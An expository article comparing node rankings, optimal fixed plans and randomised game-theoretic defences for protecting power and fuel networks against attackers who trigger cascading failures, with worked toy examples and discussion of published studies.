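A solution to a menu game is optimal only against opponents who keep to the menu. Cunningham and Tucker tested a menu of random choice and the composite ranking against trained opponents who could choose any pair of nodes. They measured exploitability as the total the two players could gain by responding to each other's strategies, as a share of all nodes. On networks of 25 nodes, this was 11.1% for the menu and 0.6% for their own method, a neural network that predicts cascades. The gap was much smaller on larger networks, at 7.2% against 6.4% for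 100 nodes and 0.59% against 0.51% for 1,000. Without its two refinements, the neural network did slightly worse than the menu at both larger sizes. On 25 nodes, the menu took about ten seconds to solve, while the exact equilibrium took eight to ten minutes. A menu is therefore a reasonable option only when the full game is too large to solve.

### Rankings as a first filter

People who favour rankings can accept most of these objections and use the list only to decide which nodes to study more closely. Li and Wu, in *Modeling Confrontations in Complex Networks Based on Game Theory* (2018), keep the ten nodes with the highest degree in a scale-free network and solve the full game over sets of those ten. If each player can choose five nodes, there are only 252 possible sets. The defender is more likely to protect nodes near the top of the list, while the attacker tends to target those lower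 down. When each player can choose only one node, both choose only from the top three.

A shortlist is risky because the attacker may choose a node left off it. With a single attack, the exploitability of the defence is the larger of two values: the value of the game on the shortlist and the greatest damage from attacking any node left off it. In the three-hub game, shortlisting only A and B simplifies the problem and raises the loss only slightly, from 3.87 to 4. The increase could be much larger on the 57-node grid with 50% spare capacity, because a shortlist of the five nodes with the highest average scores leaves out three of the five most damaging ones.

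Wu and colleagues avoid this by shortlisting the nodes whose individual loss does the most damage in simulation. This takes only one cascade run per node and catches lightly loaded nodes such as 14 and 16, but it can miss nodes that are dangerous only in combination. In the two-feeder network at α = 1, destroying both relays cuts off all four consumers, but destroying either one alone cuts off none, so a ranking by simulated damage puts both relays below every consumer. Ranking by nodal load instead puts the relays directly after the hub.

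## The case for the best fixed plan against an attacker who sees it

A defender who hardens the top of a ranking has to hope that the attacker has no good response. The defender can instead calculate the attacker's best response to each fixed plan and choose the plan with the lowest exploitability, such as always hardening A in the three-hub game.

This approach comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, and rests on the premise that protection is lasting and visible. A wall, a spare transformer or a new line stays in place for years, and an attacker can see it before choosing a target. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015), in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, assume that the attacker sees which links the defender has protected, and add that permanent construction forces the defender to commit to a single plan.

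Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, also assume that the attacker knows how the whole system works. They had teams of military officers study real infrastructure using only public sources, and found that those sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack. The assumption is also cautious, since an attacker with a poorer model of the system can't do more damage than one with a perfect model. If the defender has the right model and does not underestimate the attack budget, the calculated worst case is an upper limit on the loss.

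Two common ways of assessing risk do not give such a limit. Engineers often check that a grid can survive the loss of any single component, but it may still collapse if an attacker disables a critical combination of two or three. Analysts also estimate how likely each attack is. In an earlier tutorial, *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) object that civilian planners have little experience of judging these likelihoods and should plan for what is possible instead. The tutorial contrasts its Stackelberg games with two-person zero-sum games, but the players' interests are exactly opposed in its basic models too. The practical difference is that one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding.

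### Three nested problems

The innermost problem belongs to the operator, who runs whatever is left of the network after an attack:

min over y in Y of c·y.

Here y lists the operator's decisions, such as the flow on each line and the demand left unserved at each node, and c lists their costs. Y is the set of decisions that line capacities and the laws of physics allow. Unserved demand has a high cost, so the operator serves as many consumers as possible.

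The attacker wants to make even the operator's best result expensive. This gives a problem with two levels, called a bilevel or attacker-defender model:

max over x in X of [ min over y in Y(x) of c·y ].

The list x has a 1 for each component the attacker hits and a 0 for the others. X contains all attacks within the budget, and Y(x) contains the actions the operator can still take after attack x. The "defender" in "attacker-defender" is the operator, because nobody has protected any components yet.

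Protection adds a third level, which makes the model trilevel, or defender-attacker-defender:

min over w in W of { max over x in X(w) of [ min over y in Y(x) of c·y ] }.

The list w records which components the defender hardens, W contains the plans that the defence budget allows, and X(w) contains the attacks that remain possible. The defender moves first, the attacker sees w and responds, and the operator then runs the damaged network as well as possible.

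If the attacker sees the defence, the 2014 game has the same two outer levels as the trilevel model, but its innermost level is the cascade rule. The trilevel model has a perfect operator, who would disconnect one consumer in the two-feeder network to save the other three, while in the cascade model nobody intervenes. A real control room would presumably intervene, but imperfectly.

### How to solve them

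Trying every combination is rarely possible. In a network with 69 lines, there are more than 8 billion ways to choose eight to protect and about 860,000 ways to choose four to attack.

The usual method starts with the innermost problem, which is the operator's. If that problem is linear, it has a dual, a second linear problem with the same optimal value. The operator's problem is a minimisation, so its dual is a maximisation, and substituting the dual turns the attacker's max-min problem into a single maximisation.

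A direct replacement multiplies the attack variables by the dual variables, which makes the problem nonlinear. Brown and his co-authors avoid this by making an attacked link expensive instead of removing it. Suppose it costs $1 to send a barrel of fuel along a link and $10 to leave a barrel undelivered. If an attack adds $10 to the price of using the link, sending the barrel costs at least $11, so the operator prefers not to deliver it, just as if the link were gone. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and all the relationships are linear. Standard software can solve such programs, and it works better if the added price is as low as possible, here just above $9.

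The defender's level requires a different technique, decomposition. One program chooses a defence, and a second finds the best attack against it. The first program then adds that attack to its list and finds the defence that minimises the worst loss over all the attacks listed. That loss is a lower bound on the loss under an optimal defence, because the list leaves out attacks not yet found. The loss from the best attack against any chosen defence is an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the defence that gives the upper bound is optimal.

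A row of five sources, A to E, illustrates the procedure. A town lies between each pair of neighbouring sources, and every consumer in the town has a direct line to both. The towns between A and B and between D and E have 6 consumers each, and the other two have 10 each. All lines have 100% spare capacity, so one source can supply a town alone, and the attacker must destroy both of its sources to cut off the whole town. Each player can choose two nodes.

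| Nodes hardened | A best response | Consumers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None | B and C | 10 |
| B and C | D and E | 6 |
| C and D | A and B | 6 |
| B and E | C and D | 10 |
| B and D | Any two consumers | 2 |

Each new plan must harden at least one of the two nodes in every attack listed in the rows above it. By the last row, only the pair B and D meets this requirement. Any other plan leaves one of the earlier attacks intact and loses at least 6 consumers, so the search can stop after trying four of the 666 possible pairs.

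The pricing trick requires the operator's problem to be linear. The cascade rule in the 2014 model is not linear, so a defender who uses it has to simulate each attack separately.

### An electricity example

Brown and colleagues apply the trilevel model to a test grid with 48 nodes and 69 lines, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The players attack and protect lines instead of nodes. The attacker can make four attacks, and a single attack destroys two lines if they share towers. The defender can protect eight lines. Each megawatt-hour of unserved demand costs $1,000.

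The benchmark for the best plan is a natural rule of thumb, in which a planner finds the worst attack on the unprotected grid, protects all four lines it targets, and spends the rest of the budget as well as possible.

| Defence | Cost per hour after the worst attack |
|---|---|
| No protection | $915,023 |
| Rule of thumb | $538,192 |
| Best plan | $421,028 |

The rule of thumb costs almost 28% more than the best plan but achieves about three-quarters of the possible saving. A real planner using it would probably do worse, because the remaining four lines in the model were the optimal choice.

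The best plan protects only two of the four lines in the original attack. The attacker then ignores the other two and hits four different lines. The original four were dangerous as a combination, so protecting two of them makes the combination unattractive and leaves the defender money to spend elsewhere.

The example covers a single moment with constant demand, and its operator never overloads a line, so there are no cascades. As in the two-feeder network, a bigger attack could do less damage. Losing a line also removes a physical constraint on how power divides among the remaining lines, which can partly help the operator.

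In 2006, the group could solve the attacker's problem on full-scale grids but the defender's problem only on smaller ones. By 2015, Alderson and his co-authors reported solving a defender's problem within a few hours for a regional road network with 91 nodes and 266 one-way links.

### Why there is no reliable list of vital components

Alderson and colleagues warn that the obvious rules for identifying the most vital component fail even when the only aim is to maximise flow through a network. The component whose loss does the most damage need not have the largest capacity or carry the most flow, so these rules can't reliably replace the harder work of solving an optimisation problem.

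Suppose power travels from a source to a town in three stages, with two parallel lines in each. The lines have capacities of 12 and 8 in the first stage, 6 and 4 in the second, and 9 and 2 in the third. The operator can deliver 10 units, because that is all the second stage can carry.

| Line lost | Units still delivered | Units lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, capacity 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Stage 1, capacity 8 | 10 | 0 |
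| Stage 2, capacity 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Stage 2, capacity 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Stage 3, capacity 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Stage 3, capacity 2 | 9 | 1 |

The most vital line is the one with a capacity of 9, although the line with a capacity of 12 carries more if the operator sends all 10 units through it. The smaller line is more vital because the line beside it is too small to replace it, even though the third stage can carry 11 units and so is not the bottleneck. The alternatives are easy to see in this network, but in a meshed grid they depend on how the operator can reroute everything else, so the defender has to remove each component in turn and solve the flow problem again.

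Even a correct table of how much flow is lost when each line is destroyed alone does not help much against two attacks. Destroying both lines in any stage stops all flow. The line with a capacity of 8 is then as good a target as the most vital line, even though losing it alone does not reduce the flow.

The same problem affects the choice of what to protect. In the row of five sources, suppose the attacker can still hit two nodes but the defender can harden only one. The best choice is C, which protects both large towns and limits the loss to 6 consumers. Any other choice leaves a loss of 10. With a budget of two, the best plan is B and D, which protects all four towns and reduces the loss to 2. A defender who has already hardened C cannot reduce the loss below 6 by hardening one more node. Brown and his co-authors give a more familiar example. A community with one bomb-disposal truck would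 station it in the centre, but with two trucks it would station them in two other places.

Alderson and his co-authors examine this in an invented fuel network with 16 nodes, where two nodes supply fuel and the other 14 need one barrel each. Sending a barrel along a link costs $1, and each undelivered barrel costs $10. Without an attack, the total cost is $25. For each number of attacks, the table gives the cost after the worst attack if the defender has protected the best set of links for that number.

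| Links attacked | 0 protected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | $32 | $30 | $29 | $27 | $27 |
| 2 | $62 | $50 | $47 | $47 | $42 | $40 |
| 3 | $87 | $80 | $67 | $64 | $49 | $43 |
| 4 | $113 | $82 | $74 | $71 | $63 | $55 |
| 5 | $131 | $104 | $96 | $80 | $65 | $59 |

Against three attacks, a simple priority list happens to work, with each larger plan adding one link to the previous one, but no single list works for every number of attacks. The benefit of each extra link is also uneven. Against three attacks, the first protected link saves $7, the second $13, the third $3 and the fourth $15, so a defender who stopped after the third would miss the largest saving.

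When the defender can also build new links, the best plan can depend on the number of attacks. If protecting an existing link costs one unit and building an invulnerable new one costs two, the best use of a four-unit budget against two attacks is to build two new links. Against three or four attacks, it is to build one new link and protect two existing ones, though the choice of links differs between the two cases. Against five attacks, it is to protect four existing links and build none.

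This is awkward for a defender who has to build something permanent without knowing how many attacks to expect. Alderson and his co-authors suggest plotting each plan's worst-case cost against the number of attacks. For a budget of two units, they compare protecting two particular links with building either of two new ones. One of the new links gives the lowest cost for every number of attacks except two, where it is a close second, so they would build that one. The choice is still a judgement, since a defender who was fairly sure of facing two attacks would choose differently.

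### The same approach with cascades

Wu and colleagues model cascading failures in a network whose defence the attacker can see. In their 57-node test grid, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. This linearised version of the physical equations replaces the shortest paths used in the 2014 model. Overloaded lines fail in both models.

The attacker and defender each divide a budget among the five nodes whose failure causes the most damage in simulation. If the attacker spends a on a node and the defender spends d, the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d). There are 32 possible outcomes, one for each combination of nodes that fail, and each requires a cascade simulation.

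Wu and colleagues solve the game by particle swarm optimisation, in which a population of candidate solutions moves towards the best ones found so far. One swarm searches for the defender's allocation, and for each candidate allocation, another swarm searches for the attacker's response. The method can handle a cascade simulation, but it does not prove that the answer is optimal.

As the comparison of rankings showed, static scores misplaced several important nodes in this grid. In the game, the attacker's payoff is generally higher when the five targets are chosen by simulated damage than by the average of degree, betweenness and initial power, so a defender who planned with the static list would underestimate the attacker.

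More spare capacity does not steadily improve the defender's position. The table gives the payoffs when both players have the same budget.

| Spare capacity | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.832 | 0.088 |
| 20% | 0.747 | 0.105 |
| 30% | 0.786 | 0.117 |
| 40% | 0.786 | 0.156 |
| 50% | 0.699 | 0.143 |
| 60% | 0.727 | 0.299 |
| 70% | 0.652 | 0.181 |
| 80% | 0.724 | 0.300 |
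| 90% | 0.776 | 0.289 |
| 100% | 0.773 | 0.289 |

The attacker does better at 100% spare capacity than at 20%. Wu and colleagues explain that both the five targets and the damage from losing them change with spare capacity. The payoffs also follow prospect theory, a model of how people distort probabilities and value gains and losses, rather than being simple averages of lost demand, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. For instance, both players' payoffs rise between 50% and 60% spare capacity.

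Some of the unevenness may come from the search itself. At 90% spare capacity, the attacker spends 44.5% of the budget on node 1, which the defender leaves unprotected. Under the success formula, any spending on an unprotected node is enough for the attack on it to succeed. Unless further failures elsewhere would reduce the damage, the attacker could have done more damage by spending most of that money on other nodes, and the swarm has missed the best response.

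With 40% or 50% spare capacity, both players concentrate their spending on node 8, the most damaging target, as long as the attacker has the larger budget. When the defender has the larger budget, the attacker spreads spending over several targets while the defender still focuses on node 8. Extra resources help the defender a good deal at these capacity levels. Above 50%, except at 70%, they make little difference because the defender already does well with a small budget. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend weighing investment in line capacity against investment in protection, and suggest 60% spare capacity for this grid.

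A defender could also change the network so that fewer nodes stand out. Wu and Zio (2025), in *Attack-defense game of interdependent infrastructure systems considering cascading failures*, study linked power and gas networks and find that narrowing the gap in importance between nodes makes the system more resilient. But narrowing the gap can hurt a defender who is able to protect the most important node. If the 20 consumers in the three-hub game were divided equally among the hubs, the worst attack on an undefended network would cut off 6.67 of them instead of 10. With one hub hardened, however, the best fixed plan would still lose 6.67, compared with 6 under the original division.

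### A fixed list in practice

North American grid rules also require a fixed plan. Standard CIP-014 from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires transmission owners to identify and protect critical stations. A station is critical if its loss in a physical attack could cause instability, cascading failures or uncontrolled separation of parts of the grid. The standard also covers the control centres for these stations.

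CIP-014-3 is the version in force in December 2026. The US regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approved its successor, CIP-014-4, on 10 September 2026 (FERC, *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting*, 2026). The new version takes effect on 1 October 2028, according to *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026) by the consultancy AMPYX CYBER.

The revision changes how owners draw up the list. NERC had found that they assessed their stations inconsistently, sometimes without adequate technical studies. According to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from Ontario's grid operator, the IESO, owners must now document their method, study both the immediate disturbance after an attack and the state in which the grid settles, and consider facilities close to the station under attack. The criteria for which stations need an assessment remain the same, and AMPYX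 CYBER notes that stations outside the standard still have no minimum level of protection.

The list resembles a ranking by simulated damage more than the solution of a trilevel model. A station qualifies if its loss could have severe enough consequences, but the standard does not require finding the set of stations whose protection would best limit the damage from several attacks. Considering nearby facilities accounts for some combined losses, but losing stations that are far apart can also be dangerous, as with the two relays in the two-feeder network.

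## The case for randomising the defence

An attacker who learns a fixed plan knows exactly which nodes are unprotected, and even the best fixed plan only limits how much the attacker can gain from them. Researchers on security games, in which a defender has to protect many targets with a few patrols or other resources, argue that the defender should choose the plan at random instead, so that the attacker risks hitting a protected node. In the three-hub game, randomising with well-chosen probabilities cut the loss from 6 consumers to 3.87 while still hardening only one hub.

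### Origins in patrol scheduling

Police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to check every road into the airport at all times. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, explains that an adversary can learn a fixed schedule of checkpoints by watching and plan around it. Their program, ARMOR, assigns probabilities to the possible schedules and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It might put checkpoints on roads 1 and 2 on Monday, and on roads 1 and 3 on Tuesday. The airport police began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November. According to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, by Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), the US Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a related program, IRIS, in October 2009.

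Simple lotteries did worse than the minimax mix in the three-hub game. A lottery that treats all targets alike wastes resources on unimportant ones, and one that weights them by value still ignores how an intelligent attacker will respond. Jain and colleagues point out that people are also bad at producing random schedules by hand. ARMOR lets officers override a schedule, but warns them if their changes weaken the randomisation too much.

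In their survey *Stackelberg Security Games*, Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) count the deployed systems among the most successful real-world applications of game theory. Two of the five authors also worked on ARMOR. Showing that the systems reduce risk is harder. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, who propose a framework for evaluating ARMOR, warn that the usual tests in computer science, such as running times and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant to this question. By January 2009, police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR, which shows that they used the program but not that it deterred anyone. The case for randomising a grid's defence therefore rests mainly on the mathematics.

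### The linear program

Shakarian and colleagues find the minimax defence with a linear program. Let x(V_d) be the probability that the defender hardens the set V_d, and let v be an upper limit on the attacker's expected payoff. The program is:

minimise v, subject to

1. v ≥ Σ x(V_d) · p(V_a, V_d), summed over all defences V_d, for every attack V_a
2. Σ x(V_d) = 1
3. 0 ≤ x(V_d) ≤ 1 for every defence V_d.

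The first line contains one constraint for each possible attack. The right-hand side of each constraint is the expected number of consumers that the attack cuts off, so v must be at least as large as the payoff from the attacker's best response. Minimising v makes that payoff as small as possible. The other two lines ensure that the x values form a probability distribution. The budgets need no separate constraints because the program includes only the sets within each player's budget.

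The program remains linear even though the cascade is nonlinear, because the defender simulates the cascade for each pair of sets beforehand and enters the resulting payoffs as fixed numbers. The difficulty is the number of pairs. The two-feeder network has nine nodes, so with one attack and one hardened node each player has only ten options, including doing nothing. On larger networks the lists of options soon become too long to write down, so Shakarian and colleagues build them up gradually with the double-oracle algorithm.

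When the attacker can hit only one node, only the probability of hardening each node matters, because the damage from hitting an open node does not depend on which others are hardened. If node i is hardened with probability q_i and destroying it when open causes damage d_i, the attacker gains (1 − q_i)d_i on average by attacking it. The defender chooses probabilities that sum to at most k_d to minimise the largest of these gains. Jain and colleagues use the same property to keep their airport games small.

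The shortcut fails when the attacker can hit several nodes. Suppose that the two-feeder network has a margin of α = 1, the attacker hits both relays, and the defender hardens each relay half the time. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which relay to harden, one feeder always keeps working and nobody loses power. If the coin instead decides whether to harden both relays or neither, two consumers lose power on average.

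### Two feeders, with and without spare capacity

At a margin of α = 0.5, the network has five critical nodes (the two sources, the two relays and the hub), and losing any one of them cuts off all four consumers. If the defender always hardens the same node, the attacker can therefore target another critical node and still cause a loss of 4.

Suppose the defender hardens each of the five critical nodes with probability 1/5. An attack on any of them succeeds four times in five, so the attacker gains 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 consumers on average. No other choice of probabilities does better, since raising the probability for one critical node means lowering it for another. Randomising therefore reduces the average loss from 4 consumers to 3.2, or by a fifth.

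At α = 1, the hub is the only critical node, and always hardening it reduces the worst loss to a single consumer. The best lottery hardens the hub with probability q and each consumer with probability r, and makes all five attacks equally profitable:

4(1 − q) = 1 − r, with q + 4r = 1.

The solution is q = 13/17 and r = 1/17. The attacker expects to cut off 16/17 (about 0.94) of a consumer, so randomising saves only about 0.06.

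Spare capacity reduces the loss far more than randomising does, and at α = 1 it nearly removes the gain from randomising. Raising the margin from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss under the best fixed plan from 4 to 1, while randomising without the extra capacity lowers it only to 3.2. The lottery at α = 1 also leaves the hub undefended four times in 17, and a successful attack on it then cuts off everyone. A defender who particularly wants to avoid a total blackout would harden the hub every time.

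With a larger defence budget, randomising can save much more. The table shows the loss to a single attack.

| Nodes hardened | Best fixed plan, α = 0.5 | Best lottery, α = 0.5 | Best fixed plan, α = 1 | Best lottery, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.20 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.40 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, a fixed plan achieves nothing against an attacker who knows it until it covers all five critical nodes. A lottery helps from the first hardened node onwards, so it is useful even to a defender who can afford only two or three. With four nodes hardened, the lottery saves more than three of the four consumers.

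Randomising cannot fully make up for a small budget. Shakarian and colleagues note that an attacker who picks k_a consumers at random gets an expected payoff of at least k_a(1 − k_d/n), where n is the number of consumers. With one attack and one hardened node, this minimum is 0.75 here. At α = 1, the best randomised defence brings the expected loss close to this minimum, but at α = 0.5 the cascade keeps the loss far above it.

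### Announcing the probabilities

As in the three-hub game, an attacker in a zero-sum game gains nothing from learning the defender's minimax probabilities, so the defender does not have to find out whether the attacker knows them.

Even when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, the defender can often use the same lottery whether or not the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this for games in which the attacker hits one target and a defender who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of it. In these games, the best lottery to announce is also an equilibrium lottery for simultaneous play. The result can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once, or if the defender has to protect certain targets together, as when air marshals have to fly complete tours.

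Announcing the probabilities can also help the defender. Suppose that in the three-hub game the attacker can choose not to attack, and that an attack costs the equivalent of one consumer. The defender has no fixed budget but pays for each hardened hub. The game is no longer zero-sum, because money one player spends does not go to the other.

To deter all attacks, the defender must keep the expected gain from each at or below its cost. This requires hardening A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.833 and C with probability 0.75, or about 2.48 hubs on average. In simultaneous play, these probabilities cannot deter every attack, because if the attacker never attacked, the defender would do better to stop protecting the hubs, and attacks would become worthwhile again. A defender who commits to the probabilities first, and lets the attacker see them, avoids this problem.

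Whether randomising the defence is worthwhile depends on the price of hardening. The table gives the defender's total cost in consumers, including hardening and expected damage.

| Cost of hardening one hub | Total cost, simultaneous play | Total cost, moving first | Effect of moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.50 | 3.73 | Deters all attacks with the same protection |
| 2.2 | 6.05 | 5.46 | Deters all attacks with more protection |
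| 3.0 | 6.80 | 6.80 | None |

When hardening costs 1.5, the defender hardens with the same probabilities whether it moves first or at the same time as the attacker. In simultaneous play the attacker attacks 77.5% of the time, but a defender who moves first prevents all attacks at no extra expense. This pattern holds for any hardening cost below 60/31, or about 1.94.

At prices between 1.94 and 2.58, the defender protects less under simultaneous play, and the attacker always attacks. At a price of 2.2, for example, the defender hardens A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.333 and C never. A defender who moves first in this price range finds it worthwhile to pay for full deterrence. Above 2.58, deterrence costs more than it saves, so the defender chooses the same partial protection in both versions and the attacker always attacks.

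The same three cases arise with other nodes and prices, as long as the attacker can hit only one node and can be deterred. If attacks cost the attacker nothing, the defender gains nothing by moving first, as in the zero-sum game. If an attack costs more than the most valuable node is worth to the attacker, no defence is needed.

Spare capacity also reduces the number of hardened nodes needed for deterrence. Suppose an attacker of the two-feeder network gains from an attack only if it expects to cut off more than two consumers. To deter it, the defender has to harden a node at least half the time if losing that node would cut off four consumers. This takes an average of 2.5 hardened nodes at α = 0.5 and 0.5 at α = 1.

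### When the draw leaks

In the two-feeder network at α = 0.5, an attacker who sees which critical node the defender has hardened attacks another and cuts off all four consumers, as with a fixed plan.

At α = 1, a leak makes the lottery worse than the fixed plan. The attacker destroys a consumer if the draw protects the hub, and destroys the hub if the draw protects a consumer. The average loss is 13/17 × 1 + 4/17 × 4, or about 1.71, compared with 1 for always hardening the hub.

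The defender may think a leak is possible but not certain. The last column of the table gives the highest leak probability at which the minimax lottery does at least as well as the best fixed plan.

| Game | Loss, best fixed plan | Loss, lottery hidden | Loss, lottery seen | Highest acceptable leak probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hubs | 6 | 3.87 | 7.55 | 58% |
| Two feeders, α = 0.5 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 100% |
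| Two feeders, α = 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 8% |

The case for randomising is therefore much more robust in some networks than in others. At α = 0.5, randomising leaves the defender no worse off than a fixed plan, even if a leak is certain. At α = 1, this lottery is already not worth using when the probability of a leak is one in ten.

An attacker may also see only part of the draw, perhaps by watching one target or with the help of an insider. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, note that the deployed patrol systems were designed for attackers who could see none of it. In their example, the defender protects two of four targets. If target 1 or 2 is attacked, the defender gains 1 when it is protected and loses 2 when it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1.

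Without a leak, the best defence protects targets 1 and 2 each two-thirds of the time and targets 3 and 4 each one-third of the time, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0. If the attacker can see whether target 1 is protected, the result depends on how the defender combines the targets.

| Lottery | Defender's expected payoff when target 1 leaks |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | −4/3 |
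| Same probability for each target, spread over all six pairs | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always protected, with 2, 3 or 4 as its partner | −1/3 |

The first lottery is fragile because seeing one target reveals all four. Spreading the same probabilities over more pairs reveals less. The last lottery is the best possible response to this leak. It always protects target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by watching that target. The second protected target is target 2 with probability 5/9, and target 3 or 4 with probability 2/9 each. A defender who knows where information is likely to leak should use a fixed defence there and randomise elsewhere.

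### Walls, patches and patrols

The main practical objection to randomising is that a defender cannot move a concrete wall every week. If a visible wall is the only way to harden a substation, the defender should place it according to the best fixed plan.

Many protective measures are relatively easy to move or hide. Shakarian and colleagues give the example of updating hardware and software on a random schedule. The airport programs randomise checkpoints and patrols, and Lin and colleagues randomise sensors that detect intruders. In each case the defender can change which places are protected without rebuilding anything.

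A single random draw is enough if it stays secret, but secrets tend to leak over time. Drawing again makes an attacker's old observations less useful, but it does not help if the attacker can check the current state just before attacking. Someone approaching a site may see patrols, and an intruder on a control network may be able to tell which software version a machine is running. A random patching schedule therefore works only if the attacker has to choose a target before finding out which machines are up to date.

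A defender can also combine permanent and movable protection. Suppose the defender can harden two nodes in the two-feeder network at α = 1, and uses a visible wall around the hub and a hidden measure that moves at random among the four consumers. An attack on a consumer then succeeds three times in four, so the expected loss is 0.75. The expected loss would be 1 with two permanent measures and 0.71 with two movable ones. The mixed defence achieves 85% of the possible gain from randomising.

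Permanent defences increase the expected loss by more when α = 0.5. The expected loss is 2.4 with two movable measures, 3 with a wall at the hub and one measure that moves among the two sources and two relays, and 4 with two permanent measures. The wall always protects one critical node, but the attacker then knows to choose a target among the other four.

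## How much a fixed defence loses: the Italian grid experiment

In the toy networks, randomising the defence reduced the expected loss by from a few per cent to more than three-quarters. Shakarian and colleagues ran their cascade game on a map of Italy's 380 kV transmission grid to see how much it helps on a network of realistic size.

The map has 310 nodes and 361 lines. By their count, 113 nodes are sources, 96 are consumers and the rest only pass power along. The capacity margin was α = 0.5. They compared the load-based defence with the minimax defence in three series of games. In the first, both players had the same budget, from one node to six. In the second, the attacker's budget was one node and the defender's varied up to six. In the third, the defender's budget was one node and the attacker's varied up to six.

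Each defence faced two attackers. The first played the minimax attack strategy. The second knew the load-based defence and responded to it greedily, repeatedly adding the node that increased the damage most until the budget ran out.

Against the minimax attacker, the two defences did about equally well. An analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between averages, gave p-values of at least 0.74. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance alone, if the defences were equally good, so values this high are not evidence of a real difference. Against the second attacker, the load-based defence lost on average 15.6 more consumers than the minimax defence, about 16% of all consumers. The p-values for this comparison were at most 0.29.

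### Why the tie is weak evidence

A minimax attacker does equally well against the minimax mix and against every fixed plan in it, so the tie does not show that the load-based defence is as safe as the minimax defence. Shakarian and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the defender used a single plan would probably play a best response to it instead of the minimax strategy.

On a large network, even a plan outside the mix can nearly tie with the minimax defence. Suppose the attacker hits one node, and the minimax attack is spread over 30 nodes. Hardening any one of the 30 saves the same expected number of consumers, one-thirtieth of the undefended loss. A defender who can harden only one node, and picks one this attacker never hits, therefore loses only about 3% more than the minimax defence. Wasting a budget of six this way would raise the loss by 25%, which is easier to detect.

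### Lightly loaded nodes that do heavy damage

Shakarian and colleagues found the low-load, high-damage nodes by attacking each node on its own before adding any defence. The load-based defence leaves these nodes unprotected, so an attacker who knows this can target them. The researchers think this explains the 15.6 extra consumers.

The capacity formula may contribute to this pattern. Losing a lightly loaded node diverts little power, but lightly loaded lines have little spare capacity and can still overload.

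Studies of other grids have also found that a node's load can be a poor predictor of the damage caused by attacking it. Wang and Rong's *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid* reports that, for some values of a model parameter, attacking the least loaded nodes did more harm than attacking the most loaded ones. *Revealing cascading failure vulnerability in power grids using risk-graph* finds that choosing targets by load or degree does not produce the strongest attacks on two standard test grids and a model of the Polish transmission system.

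These nodes also complicate the comparison between fixed and random defences. The load-based defence is only one fixed plan, and may be far from the best one. Its extra losses therefore come both from being predictable and from hardening the wrong nodes.

The two losses can be separated in the two-feeder network with the extra source Q, which supplies six consumers directly. The defender hardens one node and the attacker hits one.

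| Defence | Expected loss, α = 0.5 | Expected loss, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Load-based plan (harden the hub) | 6 | 6 |
| Best fixed plan (harden Q) | 4 | 4 |
| Minimax lottery | 3.53 | 2.40 |

At α = 0.5, the load-based plan loses 2.47 more consumers than the lottery, but the defender could avoid 2 of these losses by always hardening Q. The remaining 0.47 is due to being predictable. At α = 1, predictability accounts for 1.6 lost consumers. The Italian experiment did not include the best fixed plan, so its difference of 15.6 consumers cannot be divided in this way. It measures how much worse one particular fixed plan did, and a better fixed plan might have made the difference much smaller.

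### How reliable the 15.6 figure is

In the second comparison, both defences faced the attack designed against the load-based plan. The minimax defence did not face an attacker responding to it, so the difference between the two losses may not equal the difference in exploitability.

If the attacker can hit only one node, the two differences are equal. The best response to the load-based plan is to attack the most damaging undefended node. The minimax defence hardens that node just often enough that the expected gain from attacking it equals the value of the game, and no other attack has a higher expected gain against this defence.

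With several attacks, the comparison can err in either direction. An attack designed against the load-based plan may work poorly against the minimax defence, which would make the minimax defence look safer than it is. The greedy method may also miss the best attack on the load-based plan and make that plan look safer than it is. For example, suppose the defender hardens the hub of the original two-feeder network at α = 1 and the attacker can hit two nodes. A greedy attacker starts with a consumer, because destroying a single relay cuts off nobody, and then adds a second consumer. This gives a payoff of 2, but destroying both relays would have cut off all four consumers.

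The minimax strategies in the experiment have the same weakness, because the program that computed them also used greedy responses. Shakarian and colleagues can guarantee exact solutions only when the attacker hits one node.

The statistical evidence for the gap is also weak. Shakarian and colleagues describe the attacker's payoff against the load-based defence as significantly greater, but they report an upper limit of 0.29 for the p-values, and researchers customarily require a p-value below 0.05. Individual results might still meet that standard.

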